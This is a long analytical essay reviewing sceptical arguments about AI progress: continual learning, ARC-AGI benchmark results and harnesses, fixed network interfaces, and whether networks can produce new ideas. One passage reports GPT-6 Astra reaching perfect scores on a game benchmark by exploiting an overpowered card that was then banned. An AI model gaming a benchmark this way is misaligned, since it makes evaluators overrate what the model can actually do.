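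The discussion under the essay was mainly about whether the model can get around this limit by writing notes to itself. A commenter called Alex pointed out that whatever the last layer works out can become text, which the first layer then reads at the next step. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it can do at most 96 calculations in sequence for a single token, but almost a million over ten thousand tokens. The model could write itself an explanation of matrices, store useful internal vectors for it, and use them when it gets to eigenvectors. Reinforcement learning could train it to write explanations that suit its early layers, and to try another when one doesn't help.

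Byrnes replied that such notes only make the textbook longer. If a newcomer can't learn eigenvectors from any textbook within one pass through the network, adding notes won't change that. He conceded that a model could follow instructions step by step, as a person can carry out a computer program by hand without knowing what it is for, but he didn't count that as understanding.

Many steps don't require a grasp of the whole subject, though Byrnes's reply assumes that they all do. Someone who multiplies two small matrices needs to know only which numbers to combine next, and after enough worked examples they can write further notes about the patterns. So notes could plausibly help a model learn part of a new subject. Whether they could get it as far as new research is an empirical question, and Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. Alex agreed that current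 models would fail it and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to build the missing skill. He also doubted that automating AI research would require learning anything as deep as a whole branch of mathematics, because models already know the relevant fields from pretraining.

Companies could also change the weights. A model could work something out in its notes, and a training program could then run gradient descent on the results so that the next version starts out knowing it. Byrnes doesn't rule this out, but he argues that the learning would then come from the code that collects the data and runs the training, not from anything the model had picked up by imitation. That is a fair defense of his title, but it concedes most of the optimists' case, since such a loop would extend current techniques. The loop would still need a good way to choose which experiences to train on and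 a way to avoid catastrophic forgetting.

Another commenter mentioned Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI published in February 2026. A second network reads a document and immediately produces a small set of changes to a language model's weights, without a long training run. Byrnes liked the idea but said it wasn't the "real" continual learning he had in mind. This narrows his claim a good deal. To meet his standard, a system must get new information into its weights during use and also build new concepts on top of one another, as a student of mathematics does.

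### Learning from experience

Sutton argues that language models learn from the wrong source. In an interview with Patel in September 2025, he said that they mimic what people say and have no goal of their own, so nothing that happens afterward can show them that they were wrong. An animal acts, sees the result and adjusts throughout its life. That year Sutton also wrote the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* with David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero. They expected future agents to learn mainly from their own actions over long periods, with rewards from the world instead of from human judges.

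One of their examples, Google DeepMind's mathematics system AlphaProof, somewhat supports the optimists. It began with about a hundred thousand proofs written by people, then used a language model and reinforcement learning to generate a hundred million more by trial and error with a proof checker. A model trained on checkable rewards acts and is corrected by the results, at least within a narrow setting such as a proof checker or a set of unit tests. The part of Sutton's complaint that still holds is that the model stops learning when the company releases it.

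Epoch AI's EBR-bench tests whether a released model can still improve with practice. It uses the board game *Earthborne Rangers*, which Epoch AI says is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorized it. One playthrough takes a person two to four hours, and mastering the game may take dozens of playthroughs. Epoch AI gave each system the rulebook, a card database and the map, and had it play 10 or 30 times. It encouraged the systems to take notes and told them to aim for the highest score in the last fifth of their playthroughs. In July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 remained far below the expert human score of 20 out of 21, and they played no better at the end than at the beginning. This result strongly supports Byrnes's position.

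That had changed by October, when GPT-6 Astra was getting a perfect score in more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI. It did so by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch then banned. This is weak evidence of learning from practice, because a model with the card database could spot such a card before its first game. Ou reports stronger evidence in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, which names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Their gains came from notes and repeated attempts, and were almost as large as those of human players.

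These models have therefore done something that critics of frozen weights had good reason to think they couldn't. The result doesn't refute Byrnes's stronger claim, because a new card game combines familiar notions such as hands, costs and maps, whereas linear algebra would be a new set of notions. Ten playthroughs are also much less experience than a year in a job. Some of that difference may show up in ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Weak learning on the job is one possible reason, but poor judgment or missing context would give the same result.

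### Chollet's puzzles

Chollet, a software engineer and researcher, argued in 2019 that a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, because enough training can produce almost any fixed skill. He also published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, up to 30 by 30 cells. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must apply the same rule to a new grid. In a made-up example, the first grids might contain several blue outlines, some closed and some with a gap, and the second grids might show the same outlines with the closed ones filled in yellow. Most people see the rule at once and need no knowledge beyond a basic sense of objects, shapes and counting. A puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds on average.

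Pretrained language models did very badly. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o only about 5 percent in 2024, after an enormous increase in scale. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that even the base models of March 2026 still performed poorly without reasoning. The Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, says this is because such models retrieve and blend patterns from their training data. Every puzzle has its own rule, so there is no stored answer to retrieve, and three or four examples are too few for ordinary statistical learning. A base model also has to begin its answer straight away, so it cannot first guess a rule, test it on the examples and discard it if it fails.

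The first competition, in 2020, went to a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations and solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles. In 2024 the Foundation offered over $1 million in prizes. ARC Prize (2024) described the contest as a test of whether AGI needs new ideas, and the best score rose from 33 to 55.5 percent while it ran. The rise came from test-time training. For each puzzle, the program makes many variants of the examples by rotating the grids or swapping colors, then runs gradient descent on them before it answers. This changes the network's weights for each new task, although the program normally discards the changes afterward.

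OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 at the end of 2024, in the expensive run whose cost Ord calculated. It did so by writing out long chains of reasoning, in which a model can state a rule, check it against each example and correct it. The Foundation regards this as the point when language models began to show some fluid intelligence, its term for the ability to cope with something new.

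ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. Its rules take several steps to work out, and people need about 300 seconds per puzzle. The Foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that people could solve them all. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the top score in that year's competition was 24 percent, at a computing cost of $0.20 per puzzle. A year later, four teams passed the 85 percent needed for the grand prize. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 percent on hidden puzzles, without an internet connection.

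Scores could have risen this fast because the systems learned to handle new rules, or because their training covered nearly every kind of rule in the test. The Foundation suspects that the second explanation is partly true. When it tested Gemini 3, the prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or which number stood for which color, yet the model used the correct colors in its reasoning. A developer can also have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successes, until it has practiced on millions. The hidden test puzzles are then familiar types with new details. The same objection applies to a person who prepares for an intelligence test with many practice books. The Foundation built a different kind of test because of this objection.

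### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of small video games that come with no explanation of the rules or the goal. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors, and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It has to experiment to find out what the keys do, what counts as winning, and how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and the later ones require the player to combine what it learned in earlier ones.

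The Foundation worked to keep the games new. It judged two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. It also had a program press keys at random up to a million times to make sure that luck alone couldn't beat any level after the first. A system scores 100 percent if it completes every level with no more actions than a human baseline set by first-time players. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between them.

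In March the best of the leading models scored 0.51 percent on ARC-AGI-3. By July GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78 percent, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. They also showed how much of the difficulty lay outside the model's weights. They built a harness, the software that feeds a model its observations and carries out its actions. Their harness had the model write each game's rules as a computer program, compare the program's predictions with what happened, and use the program to plan its moves. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 percent without this harness and 95.35 percent with it.

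In that experiment, people supplied the method, which was to identify the objects, find the rules, and then plan. GPT-6 Astra needed much less help in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and made up its own shorthand to keep track of them. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels.

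Astra's score depended heavily on its setup. The Foundation's standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep. The other, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and condenses it when it gets too long. Other leading models show the same gap:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
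| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score with the standard harness, at 81.2 percent. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) emphasizes the role of the harness and also notes that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after the launch. Its title is only partly right, because a better model accounts for much of the rise from 7.78 to 62.7 percent in two months under ARC Prize's own harness. The adapter mostly lets the model keep its train of thought, as human players do, so the higher score with the adapter may be the fairer comparison with people.

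More reasoning also made the runs cheaper. With the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6 percent for about $48,000 at medium effort and 62.7 percent for about $26,000 at maximum effort. The maximum-effort run cost less because Astra finished the games in fewer moves. Both are large sums for games that most people can finish within twenty minutes. Chollet's definition of AGI, which is stricter than usual, requires a system to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does. On these games, the best systems now meet that standard if efficiency is measured in moves, but they are probably still far from it in money or electricity.

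But cheaper systems are catching up. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that ran an open model on a single graphics card for nine hours, without internet access, and scored 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard. The agents tested guesses about a game in short bursts of moves and saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code in files. The entry did not train the model's weights on the test games. Frieder credits the result to many complementary choices rather than to any single component.

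These results count partly against both LeCun and Byrnes. A language model that writes down a game's rules and plans with them has a world model in the ordinary sense of something that predicts what each action will do. It built this world model from observation during use, while its weights stayed fixed. But the games avoid everything that LeCun considers hard about the physical world. Nothing changes until the player moves, the cells have exact colors, and a page of code can describe the rules completely, whereas a robot folding a shirt has no such description to work from. And since the designers limited the games to basic notions of objects, geometry and physics, the results don't show that a model could acquire many new concepts that build on one another, as Byrnes's experiment would.

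### Whether reasoning training was the breakthrough

Chollet was right that bigger pretrained models alone wouldn't solve his puzzles, as the base models of 2026 still show. People who said in 2023 that scaling was all anyone needed were wrong about that. ARC Prize (2025) called reasoning systems "on par with the invention of LLMs" but still said that AGI needs new ideas. Chollet had long argued for combining neural networks with a search through possible programs, and he described o3 as doing something similar with programs written in ordinary language. A sceptic can therefore argue that a breakthrough was necessary and has since happened.

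This idea is better described as an extension of existing methods than as a conceptual breakthrough. Reinforcement learning and the transformer both existed already, and optimists had forecast how they would be used. As early as 2016, Christiano expected most of the training to be reinforcement learning, and in 2023 Patel's imaginary believer described almost exactly how a model could learn from its own successful proofs. The sceptics identified the problem correctly, but the solution was less radical than many of them had expected.

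The same thing may have happened again. In April 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation wrote that reasoning models can automate a domain only when the underlying model already knows a lot about it and the domain gives exact feedback on what is correct. It said human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge in this way. Five months later Astra was beating typical first-time players at games it had no instructions for, although OpenAI may have trained it on many similar generated games. The games signal when a player has finished a level, so they test the knowledge condition much better than the feedback condition.

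AI systems took about five years to beat ARC-AGI-1, less than two to beat ARC-AGI-2, and under six months to beat ARC-AGI-3 with the more generous harness. The Foundation has always described the gap it measures as a moving target, and it plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that the new tasks will require a system to come up with new ideas. The earlier tests were persuasive because ordinary people found them easy, and it isn't clear that this will be true of ARC-AGI-4.

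## The argument that fixed outputs limit what a network can do

Another sceptical argument implies that neural networks will eventually reach a limit on the new ideas they can produce, however well they learn, because engineers fix their possible inputs and outputs before training. Jérémie Sublime, a computer scientist at the French engineering school ISEP, makes this argument in *The AI Race* (2024), an article in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Sublime uses "AGI" to mean a system that can do any intellectual task a person can, faster and better.

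Every network receives data through an input layer and returns results through an output layer. Engineers set the format of both layers first, and training then adjusts the weights in between to fit them. If either layer changes, Sublime writes, "the training must basically be done all over again from scratch". The early layers, which extract features for later layers, add to the problem. In a network that tells cats from dogs, they detect the wrong patterns at the wrong scales for a medical scan, so the network might accept the scan but produce nothing useful. Sublime thinks this also rules out a familiar plot from fiction, in which an AI connects itself to systems it was never meant to access.

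Gradient descent strengthens the argument, because it means the output format limits what a network learns as well as what it can express. Training changes a weight only if the weight affects the error, and the error depends only on the outputs. A chess network therefore gets no correction for any calculation that never affects its choice of move or its estimate of who is winning.

### Hard boundaries

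Sublime illustrates the argument with a drawing. A horizontal line represents all the problems in some domain, and for general intelligence the line is probably infinite. Along the bottom edge of a rectangle, one stretch of this line marks the problems that the training examples cover. Along the top edge, another stretch marks the problems the network can handle after training. If the network generalizes well, the top stretch is wider, so the sides of the shape between them lean outward. Two vertical walls mark the limits of the interface. Learning can't widen the shape past these walls, even where people can solve the problems on the other side.

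Repeated rounds of training, such as self-play, stack one shape on top of another, because each round starts from what the network could already do. Some people expect an intelligence explosion from a process like this. Sublime replies that the shape will either stop widening or hit the walls. To show why it might stop, Sublime defines a function $L$ for how far the sides lean. $L$ is positive if the network can handle more than its examples, zero if it can handle only those, and negative if it can't manage even them. Two of the conditions on $L$ concern $S_X$, the size and coverage of the set of examples relative to the complexity of the problem:

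$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial S_X} \ge 0, \qquad \lim_{S_X \to +\infty} L = 0$$

Under these conditions, better coverage never reduces $L$, yet $L$ approaches zero as coverage grows without limit. Both can be true only if $L$ is never above zero, so taken literally, the conditions rule out the generalization in Sublime's own drawings. Dropping the condition that $L$ never falls would fix the model, but $L$ could then shrink for the harmless reason that examples covering most of a domain leave little to generalize to. The drawing therefore gives no good reason to expect learning to stop short of the walls, and the argument depends on the walls themselves.

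Some systems do have fixed limits on what they can output. Heninger's *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas* gives the examples of a chess network that doesn't play Yahtzee and a network designed and trained only to output image files, which will not output an audio file. Heninger adds that models that handle several kinds of data exist, "but they have to be designed as such".

In *A Road Map to Strong Intelligence*, Paquette (2020) makes a related complaint about models that use softmax to select one of $K$ possible actions. Paquette expected more complex systems to need to add actions as they go and select several at once, and suggested borrowing methods from the basal ganglia, brain structures that help select actions.

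### The argument in steps

Put together, these objections make the following argument:

1. Before training, engineers fix the kinds of signal that a network can take in and put out.
2. The network can do only what those signals allow.
3. Changing the signals means training a new network from scratch, so no network can keep its abilities and gain a new kind of output.
4. General intelligence requires things that no set of signals fixed in advance will allow.
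5. Therefore no such network will become generally intelligent, however well it learns.

The second premise is hard to deny, but the argument makes a different claim depending on what the signals are supposed to rule out.

The most modest claim is that a network cannot produce a new kind of output. This follows from the fixed interface alone, as long as nobody changes it. AlphaZero, for example, has outputs for chess moves but none for keeping a pair of sixes. To show that the limit is permanent, the argument also needs the premise that changing the interface means starting again.

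A stronger claim, that a network cannot express a new idea, also assumes that new ideas need new kinds of output. This assumption is plausible for a chess network, which can output a move but not the reason for it. It is much less plausible for a system that writes text, since people regularly express new ideas in existing words.

In a remark about escaping AIs, Sublime claims that a network cannot cause any effect its designers didn't provide for. This is true only if whatever receives the network's signals always does the same thing with them. That is already not the case for agents, because a program can run their tokens as commands.

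The premise about general intelligence also needs qualifying, since people do science with the muscles they were born with. A general intelligence needs new kinds of signal only if its existing ones are too limited to express its ideas or produce the effects it must produce.

### Changing the interface without starting again

Sublime partly concedes the point about retraining by accepting that knowledge from an earlier architecture "could be re-used", but still insists that the new network must train from scratch. These claims are hard to reconcile, since a network that starts with useful knowledge has less to learn.

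Engineers have been replacing output layers for years. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories ends in a layer with one row of weights for each category. An engineer can adapt the network to a new task by replacing this layer with one that has a row for each new answer, then continuing training. In 2017 a Stanford team did this with a network trained on 1.28 million everyday photographs, including many of cats and dogs. After further training on about 130,000 images of skin conditions, it recognized skin cancers about as well as dermatologists did. Sublime expected the early layers to be unsuitable in a case much like this one.

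OpenAI changed both ends of a network while it was still learning. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 after ten months of training. During those months the game itself changed, and the team kept adding to what the network could observe and do. They called each alteration "surgery". In the simplest case, the altered network $\hat{\pi}$ had to begin by playing exactly as the old network $\pi$ did, whatever it observed:

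$$\hat{\pi}(o) = \pi(o) \quad \text{for every observation } o$$

A new input meets this condition if its weights start at zero, because it then has no effect until training changes those weights. The team carried out more than twenty surgeries. Late in training, they also gave the network control of a new action, buyback, which lets a player pay to revive a dead hero immediately.

The same project produced some of the best evidence for Sublime's argument. Berner and colleagues later trained a second network, Rerun, from scratch with the final interface. Rerun used about 20 percent as much computation as the patched network, which had leveled off at a lower skill level, and won over 98 percent of the games between them. A long series of alterations can therefore do lasting harm. But Rerun benefited from ten months of lessons about how to set up the training, and the team estimated that starting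 over after every alteration would have stretched the project to 40 months.

Language models can gain outputs too. Engineers can add a token by adding a row to the unembedding matrix and a matching row to the table that turns input tokens into vectors. *Grounded Token Initialization for New Vocabulary in LMs for Generative Recommendation* (2026) cites ToolkenGPT, a method that teaches a model to call tools by training only the new rows and freezing all the old weights. This comes close to what Paquette asked for, although engineers still have to add the actions.

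Larger changes need more training. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (Smith, Dakhran and colleagues, 2026) nearly doubled a model's vocabulary so that it could write languages such as Hindi and Thai in fewer tokens. *Bolmo* (Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues, 2025) and *One Byte, One Token* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) replaced almost the entire vocabulary with bytes, the small units in which computers store text.

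| Starting model | Change in output vocabulary | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| LFM2, 8 billion weights | 65,000 to 128,000 tokens | 1 trillion tokens, after an earlier 35 trillion |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion weights | word pieces to 512 byte symbols | 49 billion tokens |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion weights | 248,320 tokens to 384 | 7 billion bytes |

Smith and colleagues set each new token's row to the average of the rows for the pieces it replaced. The swap lowered the model's score on their combined benchmarks by 5.8 points. Training only the new rows recovered 4.8 of those points, and then training the whole model recovered the rest. Training all the weights from the beginning instead damaged abilities that already worked.

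The two models converted to bytes also kept most of their abilities. Minixhofer and colleagues' model, Bolmo, scored 48.9 on mathematics, compared with 55.3 for the original, but it did slightly better on code and much better on questions about spelling. They attribute most of the losses to continued training in general rather than to the switch to bytes. They also transferred a skill learned with the original interface to Bolmo. They took a version of Olmo 3 with extra training in following instructions, worked out how the weights in its core had changed, and added those changes to Bolmo's core. With no further training, Bolmo's score on a test of following instructions rose from 31.1 to 67.4 percent, about the same as the 66.9 percent scored by the Olmo 3 version.

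Zhang and colleagues' conversion took about $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Training a model of that size on even ten trillion tokens takes about $1.6 \times 10^{24}$, over a thousand times as many, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. Partway through the conversion, the model failed all 12 questions that asked for the Chinese equivalent of an English term, though it got nearly all the English questions right. After being trained on more encyclopedia text, it got all 12 right. It had kept its knowledge but temporarily lost the connection between that knowledge and written Chinese. The finished model scores 4 to 6 points worse on several tests and generates Chinese at about a quarter of the original speed.

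The retraining premise is false as a general rule, though changing an interface can take considerable resources and leave some damage. But these language models output text both before and after the change, so a better test is whether a trained model can gain a different kind of output.

### Robot movements as tokens

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) describes models that control a robot arm with eight whole numbers. The team divided the range of each part of a movement into 256 equal, numbered steps. Seven numbers describe a shift along each of three axes, a rotation around each axis and how far the gripper extends, and the eighth can end the task. One model already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000. In another, the team gave new meanings to the 256 least-used tokens. When a model was controlling the robot, a program restricted its choice to valid action tokens, but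 the model could still answer other questions in ordinary text.

This also shows how a system that picks one option at a time can produce several actions at once. The model picks a token for each part of the movement, and the robot then carries out all the parts together.

RT-2 could pick out a rock to use as a hammer by combining knowledge from the web with grasping skills from the robot data. But it gained no physical skills beyond those in the robot data, which 13 robots had gathered over 17 months. Its output format allowed many other movements, so the limit came from the training data. Brohan and colleagues published this work in July 2023, a month before Sublime submitted the article.

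By 2025 even the reserved tokens had become unnecessary. *VLA-0* (Goyal, Hadfield and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 3 billion weights, which reads images and text, to write movements as ordinary numbers, for example between 0 and 1,000. It added no tokens or layers, and engineers can get finer control by using a larger range of numbers. Training took about 32 hours on eight graphics processors. The model succeeded in 94.7 percent of attempts on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, and beat every system in the comparison that hadn't trained on large robot datasets, as well as most of those that had. After training on 100 demonstrations for each of four tasks, it also controlled a real arm, and succeeded 12.5 percentage points more often than a rival trained on much more data from the same type of arm.

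Engineers can also bypass the vocabulary. *Physical AI* (2026) describes π0, the predecessor of the model that tidied homes, in which a smaller network called an action expert reads the main model's internal vectors and generates continuous movements. *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) describes generators of this type as the more recent approach. However, Goyal and colleagues warn that training with a new output network often weakens the main model's language understanding. Action tokens keep the original training objective and so preserve more of what the model had learned, according to *BiCAT* (2026), but they can be slower.

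Both approaches give a trained model a kind of output that its original training did not include. They contradict the premise that a network must lose its existing abilities to gain a new interface.

### Where the argument still holds

Sublime's argument is much stronger for single-purpose systems. An engineer could add 45 outputs to a chess network so that it could play Yahtzee, one for each of the 32 choices of which dice to keep and one for each of the 13 boxes on the scorecard. With inputs for the dice and the scorecard, the network could make legal moves, but it would choose them more or less at random. Its chess training would have taught it nothing about dice, so it would still need nearly all the training for Yahtzee, and "from scratch" would be a fair description.

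Even here, training is often more of an obstacle than the interface. Sublime's example of rigidity is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which at first couldn't adapt to maps other than the ones it was trained on. That failure probably came from narrow training, since unfamiliar maps require the same kinds of command as familiar ones.

Heninger's remark about design also still applies. In each of these projects, people noticed that a system needed a different interface, chose the format and gathered the data, and no network widened its own interface. An image generator with no audio output can't produce sound until somebody adds one. A language model needs such help less often, because much software already takes instructions as text.

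## The argument that networks only recombine what they are given

Even if a language model has the words to express any idea, it may be unable to think of one that is really new. Sceptics who say this argue that a network can only recombine what is in its training data and its current input. They disagree about what this rules out, variously saying that a network can't add a basic idea to the existing stock, can't generalize in a direction in which its data never vary, can't create a concept and see that it is worth keeping, or can't think of a hypothesis that no data call for.

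### The span of ideas

In *Increasing the Span of the Set of Ideas*, Heninger makes the argument using the term "span" from algebra. The span of a set of vectors is every vector you can get by scaling them and adding the results. For example, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) can produce (5, −2, 0) but never (0, 0, 1), because every combination has a zero in third place. Heninger defines the span of ideas as every thought anyone has ever had, plus every recombination of those thoughts or their parts. Heninger admits that ideas may not behave like vectors, but thinks the analogy works well enough.

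Heninger claims that people can enlarge this span and that neural networks cannot, however well they recombine. The argument about people is that the span was once empty, because nothing had any thoughts. There are plenty of thoughts now, so some organism must have enlarged it. The argument about networks is that every layer recombines numbers from the one before, so the output is always a recombination of the network's architecture, its training data, its current input and sometimes some random numbers.

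Heninger would therefore be surprised if any of these happened by 2050:

- A language model that has seen only one language makes up another.
- An image classifier that has learned to match words with pictures comes up with grammar.
- An image model that has never seen any text develops writing.
- An image model that knows only photographs and naturalistic art arrives at cubism.
- An AI that has learned to fit classical theories to data discovers quantum mechanics.
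- A theorem prover that knows only Euclid's geometry devises the hyperbolic kind.

Half of these concern language or writing, and Heninger's best evidence that people can do such things is Nicaraguan Sign Language. Until the late 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another and typically used a few hundred gestures with family and friends. The government opened a school for deaf children in 1977 with 40 pupils, and by 1983 it had 400. The teachers knew no sign language and tried unsuccessfully to teach lipreading. When the school asked an American linguist for help, she found that the children had invented a language, with verb conjugation and some very unusual grammar. Heninger argues that a few hundred children had far too little time to find a grammar by searching through possible gestures, so they must be able to go beyond their inputs.

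What the children did was remarkable, but they started with home gestures, each other's company, and brains shaped by evolution. Heninger counts a network's architecture among the things it recombines. If a child's brain counts in the same way, the new language also came from architecture, experience and current input. Blind search would have taken much longer, which suggests that something guided the children, probably inherited dispositions. That makes them very good learners, but it doesn't put the language beyond what they could make by recombining what they had.

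The argument from the origin of thought has a similar weakness. The first thinking organism developed from matter and genes that contained no ideas, so a process without ideas can produce them. The argument gives no reason to think that only a biological process can.

As for the layers, the mathematical analogy breaks down at the simple function that each layer applies to its sums. A network that only scaled and added could never get anything but straight lines out of straight lines. But many networks use the function $\max(0, x)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, and

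$$|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$$

is a V shape, which no sum of straight lines can produce. A V is hardly a new idea. Still, the structure of a network doesn't keep its outputs within the span in the mathematical sense, so Heninger needs a looser sense of "recombination" and doesn't define one.

Heninger also points out that a network gives the same output whenever it has the same inputs and random numbers, while a brain generally doesn't, because neurons amplify tiny uncertainties. But unpredictability is easy to add to a network, and by itself it produces mostly noise. Heninger says nobody knows how brains would enlarge the span.

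### New strategies from old moves

Strong chess programs surprised people by advancing the h-pawn, at the edge of the board, in the middlegame more often than grandmasters did. Grandmasters later learned to use the idea. Heninger calls this a recombination of chess moves. The strategy was new, but every move in it was ordinary, so whether the idea counts as new depends on whether one describes it as a strategy or as a series of moves.

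Heninger tries to save part of the argument by distinguishing tactical from positional play. In tactical play, a program calculates long sequences of moves, and Heninger thinks the new strategies come from these calculations. In positional play, it relies on a general judgment of the board and would only recombine strategies from its training set. Heninger isn't sure that anyone could test this, because there may be no sharp line between the two.

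AlphaZero, which learned without any human games, makes the line between recombination and new ideas even harder to draw. Its search found good moves, and training adjusted the network until it favored those moves without searching. The next round of search then started from the improved network. After enough rounds, the strategies it could recombine included some that nobody had shown it.

The same thing happens with words. Ord (2024) remarks in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* that one could explain Darwin's theory of evolution using only words from the King James Bible, although the theory goes well beyond the Bible's ideas.

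Human inventions look much like the h-pawn when described this way. Euclid's parallel postulate, in its usual modern form, allows exactly one parallel to a line through any point not on the line. Changing "exactly one" to "more than one" produces hyperbolic geometry, and the changed sentence contains no term that earlier mathematicians lacked. Hyperbolic geometry is one of Heninger's own examples of leaving the span, yet judged by its parts it is a recombination. Girolamo Saccheri worked out many consequences of an equivalent assumption in 1733 and rejected them as absurd. About a century later, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky took such consequences seriously.

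In *AI can obviously create new knowledge*, Masley thinks that language models create a great deal of knowledge by combining existing concepts, but finds it hard to imagine one inventing negative numbers if nothing in its training data had implied them. In a later comment, though, Masley asks whether a negative number is itself just a combination of the step from 2 to 1 and the idea of starting at 0.

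Heninger's two claims are both plausible only if one describes human inventions as wholes and networks' inventions by their parts. If people describe all inventions by their parts, human inventions are recombinations too, and there is little evidence that anyone has ever left the span. If they describe them all as wholes, an arrangement of old parts can be a new idea, and a network that only combines things might still produce one.

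Heninger's best reply is that moving to a lower level doesn't always help. The set of possible sounds or drawable shapes may be far too large to search, and sometimes nobody knows which set to search. Heninger also doubts that people invent things by searching such sets. These are good points, but they change the claim from what networks can never produce to what they can find in a reasonable time. That depends on how well training guides the search, and a network's structure doesn't determine it.

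### Generalizing into a new dimension

Ord makes the idea of leaving one's data more precise. Suppose someone has measured a quantity at several points $x_i$ and wants to predict it at a new point $x$. Ord asks whether $x$ is a weighted sum of the measured points with weights that add up to one:

$$x = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

If weights between 0 and 1 are enough, $x$ lies within the convex hull of the data, and predicting its value is interpolation. If $x$ needs negative weights or weights above 1, it lies beyond the data but in a direction in which they already vary, and predicting its value is extrapolation. If no weights work, $x$ lies outside the smallest flat subspace that contains the data, called their affine hull, and Ord calls predicting its value hyperpolation.

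In Ord's main example, scientists measure a wavy curve along a line and work out its equation:

$$f(x) = \cos\left(\sqrt{x^2 + 400}\right)$$

They then want to know the heights on the rest of the plane, although every measurement comes from the line $y = -20$. The number 400 is the square of −20, and replacing it with $y^2$ gives $\cos(\sqrt{x^2 + y^2})$, or $\cos(r)$, where $r$ is the distance from the center. This is a circular ripple, like the one from a stone dropped into a pool, and the curve is a slice through it.

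A duller solution fits the measurements equally well. It repeats the same curve at every value of $y$, like a sheet of corrugated iron. If the scientists measured at every even value of $x$ from −30 to 30, the two surfaces predict these heights:

| New point $(x, y)$ | Task | Ripple | Repeated curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| (15, −20) | Interpolation | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| (48, −20) | Extrapolation | −0.16 | −0.16 |
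| (15, 0) | Hyperpolation | −0.76 | 0.99 |

No amount of measuring along the line can decide between them. Ord prefers the ripple because its formula is simpler than the original curve's. But a ripple centered at (0, −40) also fits every measurement and gives 0.30 at the last point, though its equation is slightly longer.

A commenter in an online discussion of *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* objected that Ord shows hyperpolation only for slices of something simpler, whereas interpolation works for any set of points. Ord partly concedes this, saying that such slices may be the only cases with a single best answer other than repeating the curve. He also notes that Bayesian inference treats interpolation, extrapolation and hyperpolation the same way. It starts with a probability for every possible function, updates those probabilities on the data, and then predicts the value at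 any point. So to hyperpolate, a learner only needs to be able to represent the simpler surface and have some tendency to prefer it. Ord leaves open whether any existing network could reconstruct the ripple.

Ord does suggest that weak hyperpolation limits the creativity of AI. His evidence in 2024 was that no general-purpose model seemed to have produced a new result in mathematics or science, but AI systems have since solved open research problems in mathematics. An exception he gives also weakens the claim. Some models turn a single photograph into a short film, which is hyperpolation because the photograph contains only one moment and the model extends it in time. Ord explains that these models trained on many films, so each training example already showed a picture extended in time. The model hyperpolates from the photograph, presumably by interpolating and extrapolating among the films.

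Heninger sees a difference between the two arguments. In most of Ord's examples, someone has already supplied the extra dimension, such as time or the $y$ axis, while in Heninger's, nobody knows beforehand what the new dimension should be. Inventing grammar is more like realizing that there is a $y$ axis than like filling in the heights along it. This makes Heninger's argument more interesting than Ord's, but much harder to test.

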